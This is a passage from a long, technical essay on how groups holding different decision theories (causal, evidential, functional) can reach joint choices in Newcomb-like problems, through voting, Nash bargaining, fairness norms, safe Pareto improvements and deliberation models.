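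With one causal and one evidential party, the show of hands in Moral Newcomb is a 1–1 tie, and the lottery is the coin toss again. Voting is more useful when one theory is indifferent. If a member's procedure leaves several options tied for first, Dietrich suggests counting her in favour of each of them. In Almost Equal Amounts, two-boxing then wins because both parties count in favour of it, while only the evidential party counts in favour of one-boxing. One-boxing wins in the same way in Empty Box. The dominance argument led to the same choices.

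### A panel of seven

Suppose a panel has three members who follow CDT, two who follow EDT and two who follow FDT. They judge three cases, each from the position of the agent facing it, because smoking only on a panel's orders would not be evidence of a lesion.

The first case is Newcomb's problem. The second is the smoking lesion, where smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. The third is Transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see that both boxes are full.

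| Case | CDT (3 members) | EDT (2) | FDT (2) | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box | one box, 4 to 3 |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke | smoke, 5 to 2 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | two boxes | two boxes | one box | two boxes, 5 to 2 |

The causal members lose the first vote, the evidential members the second and the FDT members the third, so none of the three theories gives all of the panel's answers. If the panel had elected a theory by plurality, it would have followed CDT and taken both boxes each time.

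The result depends on the table's use of the simple form of EDT. According to the "tickle defence" of EDT, an agent who notices her own urge to smoke already has whatever evidence smoking would give her, so she may as well smoke. Like some other refinements of EDT, this one also favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the two evidential members adopted it, the panel would favour smoking by 7 to 0 and two-boxing by 5 to 2, and would agree with CDT in every case.

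### What the inconsistency costs

The panel's three answers do not contradict one another. A theory that treated predictions as FDT does and held fixed whatever the agent had already seen would yield all of them. But nobody on the panel believes that theory, so the panel cannot give a reason for its answers that its own members would accept.

The trouble appears even within Newcomb's problem. The evidential members one-box because they think good news counts even when the act does not cause it. The FDT members one-box because they think the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Five of the seven members reject the first reason and five reject the second, yet four favour one-boxing. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), describes the same pattern in a legislature whose three members all want to protect a natural habitat, for scientific, religious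 and economic reasons respectively. Each reason loses by two votes to one. The legislature protects the habitat if it votes on the policy, but not if it votes on the reasons and derives the policy from them. Likewise, the panel takes one box if it votes on the boxes and two if it votes on the reasons. List reports that, with two reasons and a large group, such conflicts arise in about a quarter of all possible combinations of individual judgements.

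List contrasts two ideals of group decision. Under the first, a group needs to agree only on what to do, and searching for shared reasons is unnecessary and possibly divisive. Under the second, the group must explain its decisions to the public, and its reasons must be coherent across decisions. A committee facing a single Newcomb problem can follow the first ideal. A court would find that harder, because people need to know how it will treat the next case.

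Majority voting can also produce outcomes that every member considers worse, whatever one thinks about reasons. Suppose that in each of the three cases, the outvoted theory has ten units of value at stake and the other two have one unit each. (In Newcomb's problem, ten doses in the open box and a little over eleven in the closed one would do.) Valuing each choice as it is made, every theory then counts a gain of one unit in two of the cases and a loss of ten in the third. All seven members would therefore prefer the three opposite answers, taken together, even though a majority supported each answer the panel gave.

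This is a known difficulty for a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is true. Under the rule My Favourite Option, the one-person counterpart of the counting rule, she does whatever is most likely to be right. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory she gives any credence. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, had recommended following the most credible theory, partly because it makes choices consistent over time, but Gustafsson's later paper argues that this policy can have the same problem.

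The panel also does worse when it has more information. Suppose the doses are the same as in Moral Newcomb and the predictor is right about the panel 99% of the time. The panel can expect 9.9 doses if the larger box is opaque, because she will usually predict one-boxing, but only 1.1 if both boxes are transparent, because she will usually predict two-boxing. Before she makes her prediction, all seven members would therefore give up as many as eight doses to keep the larger box opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to EDT, which also one-boxes when the larger box is opaque and two-boxes when both are transparent, so the problem is not unique to voting.

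Because these losses arise across cases, they don't affect a group making a single decision. A group that expects a series of cases with uneven stakes would do well to consider the cases together.

### Stakes, second choices and honesty

The counting rule ignores how much each theory has at stake. In each High-Stakes problem, the two-party committee would tie and toss a coin, so neither party could give way where it had little to lose.

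The rule also ignores second choices. In the Four-Box Predictor case, which combines the two High-Stakes problems, the panel's three causal members want all four boxes and the other four members want only the closed ones, so the closed boxes win 4 to 3. Every member would regard taking everything except the gum as just one stick of gum worse than her favourite, but this option has a legitimacy of zero because no theory ranks it first. The causal members believe that by choosing only the closed boxes, the panel has thrown away a million cures. As with the three houses, there is an obvious compromise, but Neutrality prevents the rule from giving it any weight. Dietrich concedes that the rule uses only the procedures people judge right. Including the procedures they judge second best or worst would require a new definition, and the impossibility results from social choice theory might return.

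Members can also gain by lying. Dietrich describes the rule as "highly manipulable", since anyone can name a procedure that happens to select the option she wants. Members who all want to save lives do best by being honest when there are only two options, but lying may work better when there are three. If each theory selected a different option, the causal members' choice would win with three votes, but the two evidential members could name FDT to defeat it by 4 to 3. A member with a private interest can gain by lying even when there are only two options. In Newcomb's problem, one evidential member who secretly profited from the second box could name CDT and reverse the panel's answer.

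Dietrich's remedy for misreporting is to collect the procedures before anyone knows which decisions are coming and what they could gain from a false report. When the procedures are decision theories, this creates a new motive to misreport. A CDT agent would willingly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, so if the panel collects theories by then, its causal members do best, by their own theory, to name one that one-boxes. In this case, though, the false reports would make the panel unanimous.

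### Voting by axioms

Members who cannot agree on a complete theory may find it easier to agree on separate principles. Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023), in *Voting by Axioms*, propose that a group rank sets of axioms from most to least appealing. A set forces an outcome in a given case if every voting rule that satisfies the set would produce that outcome. The group works down the ranking until it reaches a set that forces an outcome, and accepts that outcome. Suppose the top set requires only that a candidate who beats every other in one-to-one contests should win, and the next set is one that only the Borda count satisfies. The group then elects such a candidate if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, as Duncan Black recommended in 1958.

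The committee could rank first the principle of never taking an option that one party's theory ranks below some alternative and the other's does not rank above it. This settles Almost Equal Amounts and Empty Box. The next principle on the list would have to settle Moral Newcomb, and the parties have no obvious candidate for it. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest that a group might rank principles by how hard it would be to persuade people to accept them. This ranking would at least not favour a theory for its content. They also acknowledge that the decisions can only be as good as the axioms.

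### Whether it matters which rule the group used

The counting rule and voting by axioms both give members the answers they want without using the procedures they believe in. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, object that people may care which rule the group used as well as what it selected. They treat a decision as a combination of a case, a rule and an outcome, and a person's standards as the set of decisions she accepts. Their smallest example has two cases, two possible outcomes (called A and B here) and the four rules that assign an outcome to each case.

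| Rule | Answer in case 1 | Answer in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A |
| f2 | A | B |
| f3 | B | A |
| f4 | B | B |

Suppose someone accepts exactly two decisions: answer A in case 1 if the group reached it by f1, and answer B in case 2 if the group reached it by f4. Her standards clearly imply that the group should answer A in case 1 and B in case 2. But a group that commits to giving those answers is using f2, and she accepts nothing decided by f2. A group can therefore use a person's standards to make every decision and still make no decision that meets those standards. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox.

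Her standards may seem contrived, but several people with simpler ones can produce a similar result. In another of their examples, the first of three members wants A in case 1 and B in case 2, by any procedure. The second accepts only decisions made by f1, and the third only those made by f4. The counting rule selects A in case 1 and B in case 2, and each decision appears to have two members in favour. But this combination of decisions is f2's, so only the first member accepts either of them. If the group had used f1 throughout, two members would have accepted its decision in case 1 and one in case 2.

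The panel of seven seems to satisfy four members in Newcomb's problem and five in each of the other cases. But if every member insists that the panel actually use her theory, it satisfies none of them, whereas following CDT throughout would satisfy three. Telling the evidential members that the panel had decided Newcomb's problem by EDT would also mislead them, because it implies that the panel would follow EDT in the smoking case too.

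Dietrich partly anticipates the objection. The counting rule depends on defining a procedural judgement narrowly, as a view about which decision should follow from which profile, regardless of how the group reaches that decision. A referee remarked that a group of democrats might not approve of a benevolent dictator who always did what the majority wanted. Dietrich concedes that the counting rule may violate concerns that this definition leaves out. Abramowitz and Mattei accept that the rule is safe when members' standards are narrow in this sense.

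The causal and evidential parties mostly seem to care about outcomes. They want to save lives, and a life is worth the same to them whichever theory recommended the choice that saved it. The FDT members have a practical reason to care about which rule the panel follows, because predictors respond to it. In the transparent case, the panel would usually find the larger box empty because it is ready to take both, and voting on what to do with two full boxes comes too late to change that.

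## Bargaining over a joint policy

The parties bargain over a joint policy, a single plan that binds both in every case that may arise. Each values the possible policies by its own decision theory, and neither has to see any merit in the other's. Unlike in a vote, a party can concede cases where it has little to lose in exchange for getting its way where it has more at stake.

### A trade across two cases

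Suppose the hospital committee expects two cases. Case X is Moral Newcomb, and case Y is the same except that the open box holds nine doses instead of one.

In case Y, the evidential party prefers one-boxing by only 0.8 doses. It values one-boxing at 9.9 doses, as before, and two-boxing at 0.01 × 19 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.1. For the causal party, two-boxing now adds nine doses whatever the closed box contains. If p and q are the probabilities that the closed box is full in cases X and Y, the causal party values one-boxing in both cases at 10p + 10q doses, and every other policy at that sum plus a fixed number of doses.

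| Joint policy | Evidential value | Causal value, above 10p + 10q |
|---|---|---|
| One-box in both | 19.8 | 0 |
| One-box in X, two-box in Y | 19.0 | 9 |
| Two-box in X, one-box in Y | 11.0 | 1 |
| Two-box in both | 10.2 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin in each | 15.0 | 5 |

The last row assumes that the predictor can predict a coin toss as well as a choice. If the parties would otherwise toss a coin in each case, one-boxing in X and two-boxing in Y gains each party 4.0 doses by its own estimate. Compared with getting its way in every case, the evidential party gives up 0.8 doses and the causal party gives up one.

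If case X were the only case, the parties would have nothing to trade. Any change in the coin's odds that pleases one of them displeases the other, so no agreement would be better for both than a fair toss.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theorists start from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the available agreement with the largest product of gains over that point:

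Nash product of A = (evidential value of A − evidential value of disagreement) × (causal value of A − causal value of disagreement)

With the coin tosses as the disagreement point, the trade gives each party a gain of 4.0, so the product of their gains is 4.0 × 4.0 = 16. No other policy in the table leaves both parties better off than the tosses do, and no lottery between policies has a larger product.

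The Nash solution does not need a common scale. If the causal party counted in tenths of a dose, every product would be ten times larger and the same policy would win. The result of a weighted sum, however, can depend on the scale. With equal weights, the sum also selects the trade when both parties count in doses, but it would select two-boxing in case X as well if the causal values were ten times larger.

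*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies the Nash bargaining solution to an agent who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the bargainers, and the agent maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of her credence in that theory. In one example, Jenny has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing and strongly favours the work on extinction. The common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If Jenny considers each choice separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each. If she considers them together, the solution is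 to let the two die and fund the work on extinction, which both theories rank almost as high as their favourite option.

The committee has no credences to use as exponents, but it could give the parties equal exponents or set them by the number of seats. The choice hardly matters here, because the trade wins whenever the evidential party has between about 10% and 92% of the weight. A party also can't gain influence by splitting its view into two near-identical ones if the two divide the original exponent between them.

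### What the parties would get without an agreement

Nash's formula takes the disagreement point as given, but the choice of that point can completely change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories in one person's head failed to agree. They consider several candidates, including the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery over which theory dictates the choice, and an outside default such as doing nothing. The hospital committee's talks can actually fail, so what would happen in that case is partly a factual question.

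Suppose that failure to agree in case X leaves both boxes shut and saves nobody. If the parties agree on a lottery with a chance λ of one-boxing, the evidential party gains 1.1 + 8.8λ and the causal party gains 10p + 1 − λ, where p is the causal party's probability that the closed box is full. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which sets λ to about 5p + 0.44, or to 1 if that figure is higher than 1. The parties therefore one-box with certainty if p is above about 11%. If failure instead gave each party the option it likes less, the Nash solution would be a fair coin toss.

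The causal party is in a weak position because it could lose up to ten doses if the talks break down and can gain only one by getting its way. Its position is weakest when it expects the committee to one-box, because it will then think that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. In that case p is about 99% and the expected loss from a breakdown looks largest, so expecting to give in gives the party a reason to do so.

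The parties agree on how many people a coin toss can be expected to save, but disagree about what they would get by abandoning it. If the committee is certain to toss in case X, both put the chance of a full box at one half and expect 5.5 doses. The evidential party thinks the committee would instead get 9.9 doses by one-boxing and 1.1 by two-boxing. The causal party holds the contents of the box fixed, so it expects 5 doses from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing.

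The evidential party's figures also depend on how the predictor treats randomness. If she leaves the closed box empty whenever she foresees a toss, the two tosses are worth 0.6 and 4.6 doses to that party instead of 5.5 and 9.5. The evidential party would then gain 13.8 doses from the trade, and the causal party would still gain 4.0.

The parties may also disagree about who would prevail without an agreement. Suppose each is 70% sure that it would end up controlling both boxes. In case X alone, the evidential party would insist on at least a 70% chance of one-boxing and the causal party would accept at most 30%, so no lottery would satisfy both. If they bargain over both cases together, each still gains about two doses from the trade. The trade fails only if the evidential party is more than about 92% sure of prevailing, or the causal party more than 90% sure.

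### Grouping, risk and extreme stakes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum, partly because the Nash solution can change with how an agent groups her choices, as it does for Jenny. Nobody can consider all the choices of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. This problem is less serious for a committee, whose members can decide what goes on the agenda, although they may have to bargain over the agenda too.

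They also object to how the Nash solution handles risk. A donor torn between two charities may want to split her money, and the Nash solution can recommend this where a weighted sum would send everything to one charity. But it treats a coin toss for the whole amount as equally good, and people who want to split their money would seldom be as happy to toss a coin for it. This doesn't seem to be a defect when the parties are separate. If each party, by its own theory, is indifferent between half the money and an even chance of all of it, none has grounds to object to the coin toss.

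The best case for bargaining, in their view, involves theories on which the stakes are enormous. Suppose correlated agents elsewhere multiplied every evidential stake by a million. An equally weighted sum would then follow EDT in both cases, but the Nash solution would still be the trade, because it does not change when all of one party's values are multiplied by the same number. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that the theory with astronomical stakes will settle everything. However, if failure to agree leaves the boxes shut and the causal party is 99% sure that the closed box is full, the Nash solution in case X is outright one-boxing even when the evidential party has only 11% of the weight.

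### When the parties also disagree about facts

So far the parties have shared all their factual beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players with different beliefs and values who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch asks which policies for the machine are efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for both players.

His theorem is that a policy is efficient if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine always chooses the act with the highest value of:

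w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(U₂)

P₁ is the probability player 1 assigned to the machine's observations, given its actions, and E₁(U₁) is the value player 1 now expects. The terms for player 2 are defined the same way. The machine therefore judges each player's interests by that player's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to the player whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

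The proof combines the two players' outlooks into one imaginary world, where a weighted coin decides at the start whether player 1's beliefs and values hold or player 2's do. The best policy for this imaginary world is also efficient for the two real players. A machine following it updates its probabilities for how the coin landed as evidence comes in.

Critch illustrates the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice everything when it detects red and Bob everything when it detects green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from half a cake. If the robot starts with equal weights, a red reading shifts them to nine to one in Alice's favour,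 and any ratio above two to one gives her the whole cake. A robot with fixed weights cannot do as well for both. If the weights are close to equal, it halves the cake whatever it detects, and if they are far apart, it always gives the cake to the same person.

As Critch remarks, such a machine in effect settles a bet between the players. A dispute about decision theory, however, gives them nothing to bet on. Before anyone opens the closed box, both parties put the probability that it is full at 99% given that the committee has one-boxed, and at 1% given that it has two-boxed. Their predictions are equally accurate whatever the box holds, so the weights stay where they started. The parties disagree about what the committee would have got if it had chosen otherwise, which nobody observes.

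A careless use of the theorem would penalise the causal party for a forecast it shares with the evidential party. Critch's formula uses the probability of an observation on the supposition that something outside the machine sets its acts. For the causal party, the probability of a full box on that supposition is p. If p is one half and the evidential party's figure is 99%, each full box after one-boxing would shift the weights about two to one towards EDT. Critch lists Newcomb-like problems among the cases his model leaves out, because it assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its surroundings, which fails when somebody can copy or simulate the machine.

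The one-boxers' better record is not a neutral test either, because the parties interpret it differently. DiGiovanni (2023) adds in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that one-boxers need not even accumulate more resources over time, because a CDT agent can precommit in the cases she foresees.

The theorem is still useful when the parties disagree about facts as well as decision theory. If the causal party thought the predictor was 60% reliable and the evidential party thought she was 99% reliable, an efficient policy would give more weight to whichever estimate better fitted her record.

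### Disagreement about what is fair

Parties who are willing to bargain may still disagree about what makes a bargain fair, and Nash's standard is one of several. Returning to case X, we assume that the disagreement point is that the boxes stay shut, and that the causal party thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Standard of fairness | Requirement | Chance of one-boxing |
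|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Both parties gain the same amount | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Both gain the same share of the most they could gain | 84% |
| Nash | The product of the gains is as large as possible | 100% |
| Utilitarian | The sum of the gains is as large as possible | 100% |

The causal party could insist on the egalitarian standard and the evidential party on Nash's, and neither demand would be unreasonable. The egalitarian and utilitarian standards also need a common scale. When the parties bargain over X and Y together, with coin tosses as the disagreement point, the standards nearly agree. Three select the trade, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard adds only a 0.9% chance of two-boxing in both cases.

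In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues tested the effect of such disagreements by training artificial agents separately and then having them play together. In one game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. Both players must step on a "cooperation coin" at the same time to collect it. These coins produce the highest total reward but benefit one player more than the other. A "disagreement coin" can be collected only by the player of the matching colour. A utilitarian agent wants both players to keep to the cooperation coins, while an inequality-averse agent wants the disadvantaged player to take a disagreement coin occasionally. Each agent cooperates by its own standard and punishes a partner who seems to be cheating.

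Each pair's score could range from 0, a complete breakdown, to 1, the best possible result by one of the two standards. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. With a utilitarian agent in one role and an inequality-averse agent in the other, the score fell to 0.12. When they swapped roles it was 0.92, presumably because neither agent's standard then required more than its partner was ready to give. Cooperation failed partly because agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

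As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which has a list of acceptable standards. When it finds that its partner follows a different standard, it picks again from the list, and it punishes only real cheating. Pairs with at least one such agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95.

However, flexible agents are easier to exploit, because an agent that will follow either standard ends up following whichever one a rigid partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off applies beyond their own design. Suppose two agents follow clashing standards, and neither player would have a reason to deviate from either standard if both followed it. Then neither agent can get more from the mixed pairing than it would get if both followed the standard that is worse for it. An agent designed to do better than this against a range of partners will be exploitable by some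 of them.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes that an agent accept deals it considers unfair to itself, but only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair deal. In an illustration that DiGiovanni quotes, an agent who thinks 100 units each is fair would also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, or 96 and 98. Under this rule, nobody gains by pretending to have a different idea of fairness, and parties who honestly disagree can still avoid a breakdown.

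DiGiovanni objects that a party might refuse to join such a scheme. A party confident that the other side will back down may prefer to keep the threat of a damaging breakdown, because removing that threat would encourage the other side to demand more.

### Choosing a decision theory as a bargaining move

So far, the parties' theories have been fixed before bargaining starts. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops this assumption. The model concerns advanced AI systems that can make verifiable commitments, and it has two phases. In the bargaining phase, each agent announces its demands and what it will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its announced alternative. Each agent's announcements come from a program it chose earlier, which can respond to the other agent's program.

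The earlier phase lasts until each agent knows which program the other has committed to. During this phase, an agent can make partial commitments, such as ruling out any share below 50%. It can also seek or avoid information about the other's commitments, or take more time to think and prepare. DiGiovanni's examples of partial commitments include following a particular decision theory, or handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow one. The model does not assume that the agents follow the same theory or will converge on one.

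In this setting, an agent may adopt a decision theory for its effect on the other side. In case X, if the boxes stay shut when talks fail, each party on the committee would like to be the first to bind itself to its own theory, because the other would then do better to give way than to let the talks fail. Suppose p is again one half and each party must either insist on its own answer or be ready to give way. If both are ready to give way, the committee tosses a coin, and if both insist, nobody gets any doses. By its own theory, the evidential party does better to insist if it sees more than a 20% chance that the causal party will give way, whereas the causal party does better to insist only if it is more than about 91% sure that the evidential party will give way.

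In the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni gave several reasons to doubt that sufficiently capable agents would all come to decide in the same way and therefore make compatible demands. Agents may have to make important commitments long before they are capable enough to converge. The best bargaining methods depend on whom an agent deals with, and different agents will have dealt with different partners. Agents may also share a decision theory but apply it differently. Two FDT agents may model a situation differently or notice different evidence, and then neither can assume that its own choice determines the other's.

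A commenter on the essay, interstice, objected that CDT agents do better by committing to act as agents with theories like FDT would, and that this creates objective pressure towards such theories. DiGiovanni replied that the pressure favours commitments that other agents can observe and respond to, but gives an agent no reason to act the same way when her commitments could not have influenced anyone. This seems right on this point, so a joint rule cannot depend on the parties' theories converging.

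### Safe Pareto improvements

Some agreements benefit everyone without settling what is fair or what would have happened otherwise. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the way parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. He proposed that an agent adopt an extra goal for others to threaten, so that carrying out a threat would do less harm to what the agent originally cared about.

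*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to dare or swerve. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will agree to toss a coin for who swerves. In the example, the players instead bind themselves to actions and payments that produce better results, then write "dare" or "swerve" on paper.

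| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the written game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Much of the improvement comes from giving the second player another option, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose it unprompted. But if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second player chooses Concede and the first pays them 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3.

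The written game has the same strategic structure as the original, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players will make the same choices in it. A player who is sure of winning and a player who expects a crash can then both accept the change. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to an outsider deciding which of two games other people will play. She can sometimes know that one game will turn out better without predicting how they would play either game.

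This method cannot help the committee in case X. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that when two players can make such commitments and can also destroy some of their own payoff, no improvement preserving the game's structure exists if the original game already has two efficient outcomes with different payoffs. One-boxing and two-boxing are such outcomes. Payments between the players make improvements more common, but the committee's parties both want only to save lives and have nothing to pay each other with.

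The parties can make a breakdown in bargaining less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method called renegotiation, in which each side keeps its original demand but agrees to a less harmful result if the demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and would trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if these clash, they fight for control without the device.

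The committee could agree that if both parties insist, it will take both boxes and destroy the dose from the open one. The evidential party values this at 0.1 doses and the causal party at 10p, so both prefer it to leaving the boxes shut, but neither prefers it to giving way. The committee would destroy a dose, perverse as that seems, because a more generous fallback, such as a coin toss, would reward the parties for insisting.

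Even this fallback creates a problem, because the causal party values it exactly as much as giving way and so no longer risks anything by insisting. Without the fallback, the causal party needed to be about 91% sure that the evidential party would give way. The evidential party should therefore accept the fallback only if the causal party's demand is the same as it would have been without it. DiGiovanni calls one version of this condition participation independence, which requires an agent's demands to be the same as if the other side had not taken part. To check the condition, the evidential party would need to know how the causal party would have acted in circumstances that did not arise.

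Parties may also prefer different safe improvements and have to bargain over which to use. DiGiovanni reports a partial solution, in which each agent has its own reasons to join and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The result assumes that agents commit simultaneously, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and do not expect others to punish them for offering a fallback. Nobody has settled how far the result holds without these assumptions. DiGiovanni adds that an agent's views about decision theory could affect whether it has reason to use such improvements, and that these views do not correct themselves over time.

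## Looking for common ground between the theories

After a bargain, each party still believes that the other reasons badly. They would have less to bargain over if their theories, fully worked out, already supported the same procedure. Philosophers have looked for such agreement in how an agent deliberates, in what she would choose before the predictor examines her, and in the results that followers of each theory get.

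### Deliberating until the theories agree

The tickle defence of EDT, which would turn the panel's evidential members into two-boxers, depends on a point about evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates it with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger if the predictor has filled the box, and feels nothing otherwise. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, she knows what is in the box, and her choice tells her nothing more. Writing T for what she feels, S for the state of the box and A for her act:

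P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Her evidential expected values are then the same as her causal ones, so she two-boxes under either theory.

Real agents get no such tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a reflective agent always has a substitute, called a metatickle, in the knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. If she is rational, whatever feature of her mind the predictor relies on can influence her choice only through those beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, reached a similar conclusion from the idea that an agent acts on the beliefs she holds at the end of her deliberation, not those she started with.

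Brian Skyrms questioned whether deliberation would take her that far. In his model, the agent keeps shifting her confidence towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. To apply this to Moral Newcomb, let a be the probability that the closed box is full if she one-boxes, and b the probability that it is full if she two-boxes. One-boxing is worth 10a doses and two-boxing is worth 10b + 1, so EDT favours one-boxing only while the gap between a and b is more than 0.1. With a 99% reliable predictor, the gap starts at 0.98. Skyrms adopted Eells and Jeffrey's idea that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain what she will do. An undecided agent therefore leans towards one-boxing and grows surer of it until the gap narrows to 0.1. The two acts are then equally good, so she stops, fairly sure that she will one-box but not certain. She ends up two-boxing only if she was close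 to certain of it at the start.

Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to decide, which would carry them past this point. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of an agent's beliefs or values, so a theory that relies on it is no longer EDT.

In Huttegger's own model, the agent keeps examining her attitudes as long as a and b differ, and the gap between them keeps shrinking regardless of how sure she is of her choice. She has no reason to stop when the two acts look equally good, because her choice would still be evidence about the box and further thought might uncover that evidence. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but two-boxing becomes better once the gap falls below 0.1, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. Huttegger shows that this result holds for many models with the same two tendencies, whatever their exact speeds.

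As Huttegger points out, the gap doesn't have to close completely. How far it must close depends on the prizes. In case Y, where the open box holds nine doses, it only has to fall from 0.98 to below 0.9, but in the usual money version it has to fall below 0.001. Introspection therefore has to be most thorough in the cases where, according to EDT, the most is at stake.

Huttegger accepts that it will sometimes fall short. An agent may believe that the predictor knows things about how she decides that she cannot discover by reflection. Huttegger says such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning that she doesn't think her choice depends only on her beliefs, values and accepted decision rule. David Lewis had objected that decision theory should also advise people who do not fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that a comparison of two theories should use the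 best version of each. That is reasonable in a philosophical comparison, but it is less useful to a hospital committee with ordinary self-knowledge. The committee's answer also depends on both parties' attitudes, so neither party could learn enough by examining only its own.

Even if the model works, only the evidential party changes its answer, and its starting probabilities would give it a reason not to begin deliberating. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will usually foresee that the committee will reason its way to two-boxing, and will leave the closed box empty. The evidential party therefore expects 1.1 doses from deliberating to the end and 9.9 from one-boxing at once. Huttegger assumes that an ideal agent uses all the information she can get by thinking, but an evidentialist who is content to one-box could reject that assumption here.

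*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies the model to a case in which neither act is better in every state. Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be and chosen that city. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies only if they meet. Survival is worth 10 units, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
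|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Death is 99% reliable, staying has an evidential expected value of 0.1 and fleeing has one of −0.9, so an EDT agent stays. A CDT agent cannot settle. When she expects to stay, Death is probably coming to Damascus and fleeing looks better, but when she expects to flee, staying looks better. In versions of CDT that allow for deliberation, she ends up balanced between the two, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. (Khan puts it at 0.474, though these payoffs and a 99% reliable Death give about 0.45.)

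Let x be the probability that Death goes to Aleppo if Tereza stays, and y the probability that he goes there if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so staying is better under EDT when x + y is more than 0.9. Khan argues that the most plausible form of deliberation moves x and y towards each other at the same pace. Their sum then never changes, so the act that looked better at the start still looks better at the end. If x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99, both move to 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4. If Tereza had thought that Death would foresee her flight only 85% of the time, the sum would have been 0.86 and she would have fled. She doesn't reach the causal theorist's balance in either case.

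Newcomb's problem works out differently because the comparison there depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which deliberation reduces. Khan proves that the same contrast holds between two families of problems, one that includes Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and another that includes Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button. Other forms of deliberation could bring Tereza to the causal answer, but only if they proceeded at exactly the right relative speeds, and Khan considers such a reconciliation forced. Deliberation would not help with FDT either, because learning about her own desires gives an FDT agent no reason to stop thinking that the forecast depends on her decision procedure.

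### Signing a policy before the predictor's examination

The parties can agree without either changing its mind if they choose a policy early enough. Suppose the committee can sign a binding policy for Moral Newcomb before the predictor examines its members. Signing a one-boxing policy would cause her to expect one-boxing, so the causal party now agrees with the evidential party that one-boxing has an expected value of 9.9 doses and two-boxing 1.1, and both sign the one-boxing policy.

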